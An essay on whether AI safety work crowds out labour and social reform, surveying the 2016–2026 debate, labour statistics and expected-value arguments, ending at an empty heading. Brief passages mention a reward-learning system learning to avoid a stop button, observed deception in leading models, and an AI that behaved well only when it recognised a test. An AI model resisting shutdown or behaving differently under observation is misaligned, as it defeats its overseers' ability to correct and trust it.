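# Does AI safety compete with labour and social reform for attention and resources?

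## What AI safety and social reform might compete for

AI safety work is research, advocacy and policy meant to prevent severe accidents, misuse or loss of human control involving advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Labour and social reform is a much older and broader effort to protect jobs, pay, working conditions, equality and civil rights. Over the past decade, reformers have also taken on the harms that AI does to each of these. Some reformers think that people who warn of an AI catastrophe draw press coverage, grants, promising graduates and legislators' attention away from them. Safety advocates mostly reject this claim, for differing reasons.

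Two examples from 2016 illustrate the work. Google proposed building a "red button" into its AI systems, which researchers could press if a system seemed to be getting out of control. This is difficult because a system that learns by collecting rewards earns none while idle, so it may learn to avoid whatever leads to a stop. That May, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published an investigation of software that many judges used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The investigation found that the software wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

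The button is safety work, while the investigation is part of reform. The button reflects a larger fear that a system more capable than its makers might permanently escape their control. Many safety researchers consider this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Reformers deal mainly with immediate harms, which AI is already causing or is about to cause, such as job loss, biased decisions, surveillance and fraud. The distraction argument is that talk of existential risk from AI draws attention and resources away from immediate harms.

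### Four resources and three terms

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects the complaints that AI safety advocates and social reformers make about each other. Reformers accuse safety advocates of distracting "regulators, academics, and funders", and safety advocates sometimes dispute that attention is imbalanced in this way. The general public's attention is a fourth resource in dispute.

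AI safety and social reform might compete for public attention, money, skilled people, and lawmakers' time and goodwill. Public attention, which shows up in news coverage, web searches and conversation, is the hardest to measure. It probably affects the other three, since donors, students and legislators read the news too. Money comes from foundations, government research budgets and companies. Skilled people have limited time, so a doctoral student who spends five years studying how to control advanced AI systems can't use those years to audit hiring software. Legislative committees have a limited number of hearing days, and a legislator who has just fought the technology companies over one bill may not want to fight them again over the next.

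In economics, the opportunity cost of using such a resource is the value of its best alternative use. Suppose a foundation gives $1 million to a laboratory that studies runaway AI. If the foundation would otherwise have funded a legal clinic for delivery drivers, the opportunity cost is the value of the clinic, and social reform loses the funding. The drivers lose nothing if the money would otherwise have gone to an observatory, because the loss is then to astronomy. Every grant has an opportunity cost, but it takes further evidence to show that a particular cause lost funding.

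The distraction argument depends on the narrower idea of crowding out, in which an increase in one cause's resources reduces another's below what they would otherwise have been. Two causes can instead be complements, meaning that progress or attention for one helps the other. For example, a frightening story about runaway AI might lead readers to one about biased courts.

### A pool of attention

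Suppose, for example, that the public gives 100 units of attention to the dangers of AI, of which 60 go to reform and 40 to safety. (A unit could be a newspaper article or an hour of broadcasting.) Then safety warnings make the headlines, and people who had never thought about AI start to follow the subject. Total attention grows, but much of the new interest goes to the warnings, so reform's share drops from 60% to 50%.

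Whether reform has gained or lost depends on how far the pool has grown:

| Pool after the warnings | Reform's 50% | Change from 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 55 | −5 |
| 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 130 | 65 | +5 |

When reform's share falls from 60% to 50%, the pool must grow from 100 to 120 for reform to still receive 60. In general, the pool must grow by a factor of at least the old share divided by the new one, which here is 0.6 divided by 0.5, or 1.2. If reform's share had dropped to 30%, the pool would have had to double.

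In the bottom row, reform has a smaller share of the conversation than before, even though more people than ever are hearing about it. A reformer can complain about the smaller share while a safety advocate points to the larger audience, and both are right. Disputes about money, researchers and laws also depend on the size of the pool and reform's share of it. In those disputes, the pool is all the money donors spend on AI's harms, all the researchers who study them, or all the hours a legislature gives them.

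The table's one serious fault is that it compares reform's position with the past. Crowding out is defined by comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and the two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose a popular new chatbot was about to raise interest in AI anyway, and that without any safety warnings the pool would have reached 125 with reform's share still at 60%. Reform would then have had 75 units, so the 65 in the bottom row is a loss of 10, although the table shows a gain of 5. Or suppose the public was tiring of AI, and the pool would have shrunk to 90 without the warnings. Reform would then have had 54 units, so the 55 in the top row is a gain of 1, although the table shows a loss of 5.

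Any claim that safety advocates have harmed reform, or that they have not, relies on an estimate of what would have happened without their warnings, which nobody can observe. A chart of rising or falling coverage can inform that estimate but is not enough on its own.

### How the quarrel arose

The argument goes back in print at least to October 2016, when the scholars Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo published a comment in *Nature* titled *There is a blind spot in AI research*. Both had helped organise the four workshops behind a White House report on the future of AI, published the same month. They argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms, and that there was no agreed method for assessing the lasting effects of those systems on people.

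Crawford and Calo wanted what they called social-systems analysis. In one of their examples, a machine-learning technique for predicting which pneumonia patients would develop complications worked well in most situations, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as people who had needed further care. Finding the error required knowing how the hospital worked as well as how the software did. Crawford and Calo asked governments, foundations and corporations to invest much more in such research, so both researchers' attention and funders' money were in dispute from the beginning.

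They objected to the dominance of hypothetical situations in public debate, above all the superintelligent machine that rules or destroys humanity. They also mentioned the "red button" in their article, as one of several steps companies were taking in response to public concern, and called that whole approach valuable but insufficient.

The quarrel reached a far larger audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter, which eventually drew 31,810 signatures, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. Loss of control was the most dramatic danger it raised, but the signatories also asked whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling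 ones", and called for institutions to cope with the economic disruption that AI would cause.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The four signatories had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which the institute had cited in support of its letter. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that it dealt with none of the ongoing harms, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few hands. The institute had mentioned jobs and propaganda, but as possible future problems.

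On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is only about extinction, but the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that it was crucial to address the harms people were already feeling. A journalist who quoted only the statement would therefore have conveyed a narrower message than the organisers did.

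*Nature* answered in June with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (reprinted in part by the AI Now Institute). It argued that doomsday talk served technology firms and shut other communities out of the discussion. In July, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) objected that such critics wanted to push the question of existential risk aside, "or into the distant future". In August, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) argued in *Time* for discussing both doomsday and present-day risks. By the end of that summer, most of the positions people still hold had appeared in print, with very little measurement to support any of them.

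### The trouble with "near-term" and "long-term"

Much of this exchange ran on a pair of labels, with reformers on the side of "near-term" problems and safety advocates on the side of "long-term" ones. Three years earlier Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, had argued that the labels squeeze at least four separate questions into one:

- Capabilities: does the work concern today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
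- Impacts: does it concern effects on society now, or effects much further off?
- Certainty: are the effects well understood, or speculative?
- Extremity: does the researcher care about effects of every size, or give priority to the very large ones?

Each of these is a matter of degree, and the answers need not line up. Prunkl and Whittlestone's best example is injustice that today's algorithms cause but that may prove long-lasting or even irreversible. The capability is current and the impact is long-term, so neither label fits, and they suspected that researchers had neglected such questions for that reason. (They said that their own research was mostly of this kind.)

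Prunkl and Whittlestone also thought that the labels led people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

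Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that what divides the two camps may be a tension between working on problems that are well understood and working on problems that would be enormous if they came about. If so, much of the disagreement has little to do with timing. Values also matter, since someone who believes that the worst-off should come first has a reason to work on AI and social justice whatever she thinks about superintelligence.

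Bristow and colleagues doubt that "near-term" and "long-term" are accurate labels even about time. Bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, so they are not only near-term problems. Failures to control AI systems, the standard "long-term" worry, could in their view do significant harm within a decade and may already be doing so. Safety advocates also treated misuse as a present concern. The Center for AI Safety listed malicious use among the "immediate" risks in the same release that carried the extinction statement. This overlap makes the shares in the pool example harder to measure. A news story about criminals who use a chatbot to defraud pensioners is about both AI misuse and an immediate harm, so anyone measuring the shares has to decide which cause to count it under.

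### AI and jobs in late 2026

US employers already blame AI for some job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the cuts that US employers announce each month and records the reasons they give. In November 2026, employers blamed AI for 28% of the cuts, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). These employers included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies. From January to November, the firm counted 142,393 cuts attributed to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. That was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

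These are employers' own explanations, and a company may prefer to credit automation for cuts it would have made anyway. A comparison with what would otherwise have happened is better evidence. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, reports such a comparison by researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, who estimated that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been.

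The wider labour market looks much calmer. Announced cuts of all kinds were down 41% on the year before (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026), and unemployment in November was 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023. In *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares that figure with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres. Those jobs may help the economy as a whole, but they are not much use to a laid-off graphic designer without construction skills.

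## The view that safety warnings take resources from reform

Many of the people who make the distraction argument were studying AI's harms, or organising against them, well before ChatGPT. They argue that attention is finite, that technology companies use distant dangers to shape regulation, and that the people AI already hurts have the least say in which dangers count. Each of these claims could be true without the others, and critics differ in which they stress.

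### Finite attention

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the most careful case that safety warnings take attention from reform. Three of the four authors are professors in Montreal, and the fourth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google. They objected to the Center for AI Safety's call to make extinction risk a "global priority". They argued that lawmakers, academics and funders can deal with only so many problems, so making one danger a priority means putting others behind it. They feared this would set back work on privacy, biased decisions and AI's effects on workers.

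Many people who warn of extinction also want action on these problems. Richards and colleagues replied that people take cues from each other about what to pay attention to, so public discussion tends to focus on one subject.

They also wrote that putting existential risk first may hamper work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Training and software that protect people from AI-assisted scammers would also help against a manipulative superintelligence. But a rule written with superintelligence in mind could do damage now. For example, limits on the open release of models might help to prevent a runaway system, but they might also hinder efforts to make AI transparent and to prevent monopolies.

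This asymmetry doesn't follow from finite attention, because time spent on reform is also unavailable for safety work. Richards and colleagues must also show that work on present harms helps with the larger danger, while safety work does little about present harms. They partly concede that safety work can help, since they name some safety research that would bring immediate benefits, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems.

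They wanted safety research to have a lower priority, not to stop, because they thought extinction by a rogue AI was very unlikely. They compared it to an asteroid strike, which people know is possible but spend little to prevent because climate change is more pressing. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater could accept everything they say about finite resources and still rank the causes the other way. Price and Connelly similarly complained that *Nature*'s editors had not considered the consequences of being wrong.

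### Who gains from talk of extinction

Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender are blunter about motives. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, printed in Scientific American in February 2024, they accused corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. Their examples were a Microsoft paper that claimed to find intelligence in GPT-4's output and OpenAI's own technical reports on the model. They also complained that AI executives who met President Biden in the summer of 2023 had made only "toothless" voluntary commitments that alluded to theoretical catastrophes instead of emphasising real harms. Meanwhile, they wrote, some employers were using management software to underpay people, and others were laying off workers from stable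 jobs and rehiring them at lower pay to correct the output of automated systems.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the argument of a June 2023 *Nature* editorial that doomsday stories encourage nations to race each other to develop AI. According to the editorial, the race brings companies investment, weakens calls to regulate them, and makes a conflict fought with AI weapons more likely.

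Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said in a May 2023 interview that speculation about AI destroying humanity was distracting people from the handful of corporations that decide what the technology does and whom it serves (*Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, Fast Company). *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) similarly argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

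Companies can benefit from warnings about catastrophic risk or from dismissing them, which weakens arguments based on who benefits. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved our full attention, and he was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Agüera y Arcas works for Google. A company that faces a strict law on catastrophic risk has an obvious reason to call the law a distraction. Records of what companies asked legislators for would be better evidence than their presumed motives. The closest evidence Hanna and Bender offer is the voluntary commitments.

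### Whose dangers count

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to warn about AI, he told CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Google had fired Gebru in 2020 after she refused to withdraw a paper about AI's harms to marginalised groups. Meredith Whittaker had organised Google employees against a contract to build AI for military drones. She says the company forced her out over such work, while Google says she chose to leave. She told Fast Company that Hinton had not supported any of them when they were taking risks. She took his remark to mean that harms to Black people, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs were not existential to him.

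In another interview from 2023, which Doug Belshaw excerpts in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Whittaker argued that waiting for a threat to even the most privileged person in the world implies that harm to everyone else doesn't matter until then.

Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, gave examples of such harm in Democracy Now!'s *How AI Is Enabling Racism & Sexism*. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a crime. He spent about 30 hours in custody. Buolamwini also described people who earn one or two dollars an hour labelling toxic material in AI training data. She gave the interview in June 2023, just after a meeting with President Biden that had opened with cases like these and left her hopeful. The extinction statement had come out three weeks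 earlier, so at least in this case its publicity had not kept reformers from meeting the president.

Whittaker objects that politicians took AI seriously only once powerful men felt threatened. That objection would still apply if reform had lost no attention, or even if its audience had doubled, so surveys and search data can't refute it.

### What has changed since 2023

Hanna and Bender have not softened their criticism of the industry's hype, which they expanded into a book, *The AI Con* (2025). According to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), Bender still worries more about immediate risks and thinks companies use the term "AI" mainly to get money from venture capitalists.

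AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, has revised the argument more. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from no earlier than August 2025, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously and accept that accountability work and safety research could in theory inform each other. They blame the conflict on longtermism, which they define as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate decisions. If a trillion future lives are at stake, a 1% chance of losing them counts as 10 billion lives, more than everyone alive today, and outweighs any present injustice. On this account, people who rank causes this way will put reform second however much attention is available. The charge is more precise than the ones from 2023 but narrower, because it doesn't apply to a safety advocate who expects trouble within her own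 lifetime and gives no thought to the far future.

Some of what the critics wrote in 2023 is now out of date. Hanna and Bender denied that language models had any ability to reason and likened them to enormous Magic 8 Balls. They also dismissed as junk science OpenAI's claim that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. This doesn't weaken their argument about labour, since a machine that can do difficult work threatens more jobs than one that can't.

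Richards and colleagues expected a series of "checkpoints" to give people time to intervene. An AI that eliminated humanity would lose the people who mine its metals, make its chips and run its power stations, so the economy would have to be fully automated first. Full automation remains a long way off, but the argument also assumes that people would recognise a dangerous system. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of catastrophe, acknowledge in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. Richards and colleagues' warning that AI would disrupt creative and administrative work has held up better.

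### The labour version

The critics of 2023 mostly wanted less talk of extinction. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, want safety researchers to take up the cause of labour themselves. They argue that the field concentrates on harmful content, manipulation and existential risks, when the greatest immediate danger may be the loss of people's agency and dignity at work. They list six harms:

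- Competing companies rush out poorly tested systems and make jobs insecure, so that people can no longer plan their saving and spending over a stable career.
- Automation arrives faster than workers can adapt, and it favours the highly skilled.
- The gains go to a few companies and their investors, while workers lose bargaining power.
- Poorer countries come to depend on AI that richer countries build and write the rules for.
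- Students learn less. In one experiment, those who used GPT-4 as a "crutch" while practising maths did worse on their own.
- Companies train models on copyrighted work without fair payment, and the models then compete with the people who made it.

Their best evidence comes from online freelance markets. After ChatGPT's release, weekly posts for work that AI could easily automate, such as writing and coding, fell by 21% compared with posts for manual-intensive work. Image generators had a similar effect on posts for image-creation jobs, which fell by 17%. The comparison with manual work helps separate AI's effect from a general slump, but the findings may not apply to most workers, who have employers.

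Several of the remedies are traditional labour policy: better unemployment insurance, stronger safety nets, retraining, and a place for unions in making AI policy. Others are specific to AI. Hazra and colleagues want open models and open training data to weaken the largest companies, and clear rules on disclosing AI use in schools and universities. They would make watermarks compulsory because no company will mark its output thoroughly by choice, for fear of making its product look worse than its rivals'. Companies would also have to disclose their training data and pay royalties in proportion to what each work contributed.

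They don't favour simply slowing AI down, since development might move to other countries. They answer the view that safety should deal only with catastrophes by arguing that falling prosperity and growing inequality could build up until they destabilise a society. They add that people judge long-term risks badly, citing Swoboda and colleagues. But Swoboda and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, suggesting that more drastic precautions may be needed if leading experts disagree so wildly about the danger.

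Hazra and colleagues show that AI may hurt workers, but they don't measure how little of the safety field's effort goes to the problem. They also don't claim that safety work caused the neglect, and labour research could be short of researchers for other reasons. Their proposal would itself create competition for resources, though, because a safety laboratory with a fixed budget would have to cut something else to hire labour economists.

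### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Academic journals had carried few careful versions of the distraction argument. (Nancy Jecker and other ethicists published one in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, which UW Medicine's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* summarises.) Swoboda and colleagues therefore reconstructed it from the popular press. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. In their version, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

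- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy while they push for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future developments.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms of AI today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

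Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings of extinction contributed. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the money and alarmed people. A defender of the view can answer that ChatGPT may explain most of the boom while frightening stories about all-powerful machines added to it. But this shows only that warnings could have contributed, and anyone who claims they did still needs evidence. Even if warnings did increase investment, the extra money could pay for work on current harms as well as future ones.

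Academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement alongside AI executives. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that business leaders have long used their money and power to dominate policy in many fields, and that they usually play risks down, as the tobacco industry did. A defender of the view might reply that a list of signatures doesn't show who gets to negotiate with a president. The tobacco comparison is also less helpful than it looks, because a company can play down the harm its product does now by talking about what a future product might do.

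**Corporate framing.** Swoboda and colleagues cite two incidents from 2024 against the claim that companies talk about existential risk to distract from current harms. Google's chief executive called biased output from the company's image generator "unacceptable", and whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Neither is strong evidence. Google could hardly ignore a public embarrassment, and a company can keep its own safety problems quiet while talking about the fate of humanity. The better objection is that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened people tend to want more of it. Swoboda and colleagues accept that such framing could distract if it were very abstract and explicitly played down current harms.

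California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. These examples show that politicians had not abandoned immediate harms. But the catastrophic-risk bill still took up legislators' time, because they had to debate and pass it before Newsom could veto it.

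Swoboda and colleagues also question whether these effects lead to distraction, because they doubt that attention to one risk must come at the expense of another. They cite suggestive evidence that concern about existential risk can draw attention to other risks as well. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have since tested this in experiments. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some distraction. For example, someone worried about current AI might fund work to remove bias and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that useless.

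They also dispute the conclusion directly, noting that searches for AI ethics and funding for AI ethics organisations had held steady or grown. But reform might have grown faster without the warnings. They grant that the British government's AI Safety Summit of 2023 emphasised existential risk, but consider this normal for an international meeting, much as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss. A critic could fairly answer that space on a summit's agenda is one of the scarce resources in dispute.

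The objections weaken the claim about companies most. Swoboda and colleagues say they were not trying to reproduce any one critic's reasoning, and the argument from finite attention does not depend on any of the four effects. It requires only that warnings of extinction take up some attention and that reform would otherwise have received it. The second assumption is doubtful, because a reader who skips an article on superintelligence may read about football instead of reform.

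### Precautions that might themselves do harm

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is probably a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet, which may transform society over decades but will remain under human control. They argue that if this is right, drastic precautions against superintelligence would make things much worse.

They have in mind nonproliferation policies, which limit how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. Examples are licences to build advanced models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such rules reduce competition and leave the market to fewer companies. In a world of normal AI, the main dangers come from people and companies using the technology for their own gain, which leads to job losses, worse working conditions and growing inequality. A policy that concentrates power therefore worsens these dangers. It also leaves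 many products dependent on the same few models, so one security flaw can affect them all.

If a licensing law left only two companies able to offer advanced AI, a trade union that wanted to run its own model to check how employers set pay would have to buy access from one of them, on that company's terms. The union would be worse off even if it had ample press coverage and funding. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a law like this passing and working as its supporters intended, whereas the distraction argument concerns laws that never pass because legislators are busy elsewhere. A legislature with unlimited time would still have to decide whether to allow open models. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat the two problems differently, since they see room for healthy compromise over research funding but call the tension between these policies inescapable.

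The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor starts from their admission that promoting open models would help to govern normal AI but would risk releasing a superintelligence that nobody could control. Either promoting or restricting open models could therefore be a mistake, and one mistake may be harder to correct than the other. A government that has allowed a monopoly can later tax it, regulate its prices or break it up, but it might get no second chance after losing control of a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor describe normal AI as the median outcome, but a policy suited to the median can still be reckless if a less likely outcome is much worse. They would answer that nobody has a sound basis for estimating such probabilities, and that nonproliferation itself makes catastrophes more likely by leaving society dependent on a few defences that might fail.

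Neither side can settle this without knowing what kind of technology AI will become, but they disagree about only part of what safety advocates want. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support more research on AI's risks, transparency rules for developers, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and early warning systems. They expect these measures to help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

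## The view that the larger danger has first claim

Some safety advocates agree with Richards and colleagues that putting extinction first means giving other problems lower priority, and they think this is right. They argue that an existential catastrophe would be vastly worse than anything a bad labour policy could do, and that a later government can correct a bad policy but nobody can undo an extinction. They also argue that because so few people work on preventing extinction, each additional person does an unusual amount of good.

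In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general case for this view without mentioning labour. He thought unselfish effort was too scarce to waste on "a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". By his estimates, reducing existential risk does more good than almost any other good cause.

### The size of the loss

Bostrom borrowed fellow philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger gap is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was much bigger, because extinction also ends everything humanity might have gone on to do. Bostrom supposed that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, which leaves room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> (ten million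 billion) lives of normal length. On that assumption, lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving 100 million people.

He assumed that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumed that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it, even if that person will exist only because of choices we make now. Someone who thinks we owe more to people already alive can reject the second assumption, and then most of the 10<sup>16</sup> lives are no longer counted.

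Expecting a high risk in every century also weakens the argument from the far future. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics describes a model in which a higher risk in every century makes it less valuable to lower the risk in this one, since people who survive this century will probably die out in a later one. At a risk of 20% per century, lowering this century's risk is worth at most five times the value of a single century. Someone who thinks the risk is high today can claim an astronomical payoff from lowering it only if they expect the danger to pass.

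In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones makes a case for such spending that gives no weight to future generations. American government agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person.

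Jones calculates what share of its output society should spend on prevention by multiplying the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk and the value of a person's remaining life. He assumes that 1% more spending would cut the risk by 0.01% of its level, that the risk is 1%, and that a remaining life is worth 180 years of average consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, or roughly 1.8% of output. Across his fuller simulations, the best share averages more than 8%.

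Jones took the value of a life from government practice and the risk from expert opinion, but he had no measurement of how well spending reduces the risk. He tried values from no effect to almost complete success, and found that the best amount to spend was nothing when the risk was low and spending achieved little. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even at very low estimates of the risk, society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. But their comparison assumes that the money removes the risk entirely.

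### What one grant would have to achieve

Suppose a donor can save 100 lives, with near certainty, by paying for inspections of dangerous warehouses. The same money spent on safety research would lower by *x* the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people alive. On average, the research would save 8 billion times *x* lives, which equals 100 when *x* is 1 in 80 million. If *x* is larger, a donor who counts only expected lives should pay for the research. At 1 in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average, 80 times as many as the inspections.

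The break-even *x* depends on how many lives the disaster would take:

| Lives lost | Break-even *x* |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 80 million |
| 10<sup>16</sup>, counting future people | 1 in 100 trillion |

On paper, safety looks like an easy choice, because a 1 in 80 million reduction in risk seems small enough for a serious project to achieve. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves writes more cautiously that even a tiny reduction "could plausibly" score very highly.

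But the donor can't find out whether a project meets the target. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The gap between those estimates is 4 million times the break-even *x*. Both are estimates of the whole risk, and the effect of a single grant is harder still to judge.

*x* could also be negative. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that licensing laws make catastrophe more likely, a campaign for such a law could raise the risk. An increase of 1 in 80 million would cause 100 deaths on average.

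The warehouse inspections also have an unknown effect on existential risk, their own *x*. Bostrom wrote that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its indirect effect on existential risk, good or bad, than through the lives themselves. By the same reasoning, the inspections' *x* might outweigh the benefit to the 100 workers, so the donor is comparing two unknowns. A safety advocate can reasonably reply that research aimed at the risk will probably change it more than inspections will, but that is a judgement about the research and doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

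### How likely the danger has to be

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that people who dismiss the danger overlook a basic rule of risk management. The worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather would damage its seals. NASA's managers had been aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

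Price therefore thinks the two sides don't carry the same burden of proof. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Similarly, anyone who sets aside a possible extinction has to be extremely sure, and Price didn't think the editors of *Nature* had the expertise to be that sure.

Price answers the objection that nobody has solid probabilities for AI by arguing that decisions about risk often rest on experts' rough judgements, and that doing nothing is also a decision. He also considers "Pascal's mugging", the worry that even a minuscule chance of a big enough threat could justify almost anything. He replies that experts' estimates for AI are far from minuscule. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't help the donor, because the risk can be large even when *x* is minuscule. Price thinks limited time and money are a reason to work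 on short-term and long-term risks together, and he doesn't ask for resources to be taken from reform.

### Harm now and harm later

Before ChatGPT appeared, the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in the *Washington Post* about the damage AI was already doing, above all to employment, and concluded that people should "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that present harm from AI doesn't rule out a larger danger later. He wrote that nobody would take the wildfires climate change is causing today as evidence that it can't cause famine in 2100.

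Alexander is right about the logic, but Acemoglu could have made a better argument, that harm we can see and measure should come before harm we can't. This argument would leave open whether superintelligence is dangerous, and the break-even sum can't refute it without an estimate of *x*.

Alexander also doubted that AI was eliminating many jobs yet. A paper Acemoglu co-wrote had found that workplaces exposed to AI cut hiring for non-AI jobs, but it detected no effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. The Stanford estimate for young workers has since made Alexander's doubt look dated, although he did expect unemployment later. Acemoglu's claim that AI was nowhere near true reasoning has dated at least as badly.

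Some of the best objections came from Alexander's readers, whom he quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. One complained that believers talk as if catastrophe were likely and then, when challenged, fall back on the claim that even a small chance is enough. Alexander suggested that different people might often be making the two claims. Another reader imagined an engineer in Constantinople in 1400 who sees gunpowder weapons improving and calls for a committee to prevent explosions big enough to destroy a city. The engineer is right about the danger, but the committee can do nothing useful because nobody has discovered uranium, so *x* is zero.

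Alexander answered that people can find an analogy for either side, and that AI researchers already had small versions of the problem to practise on. In one experiment, an AI learned to recognise when it was in a test environment, behaved well there, and misbehaved again afterwards. Such examples put researchers in a much better position than the engineer, but a donor still can't tell from them how much a grant would achieve.

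### Both dangers on one scale

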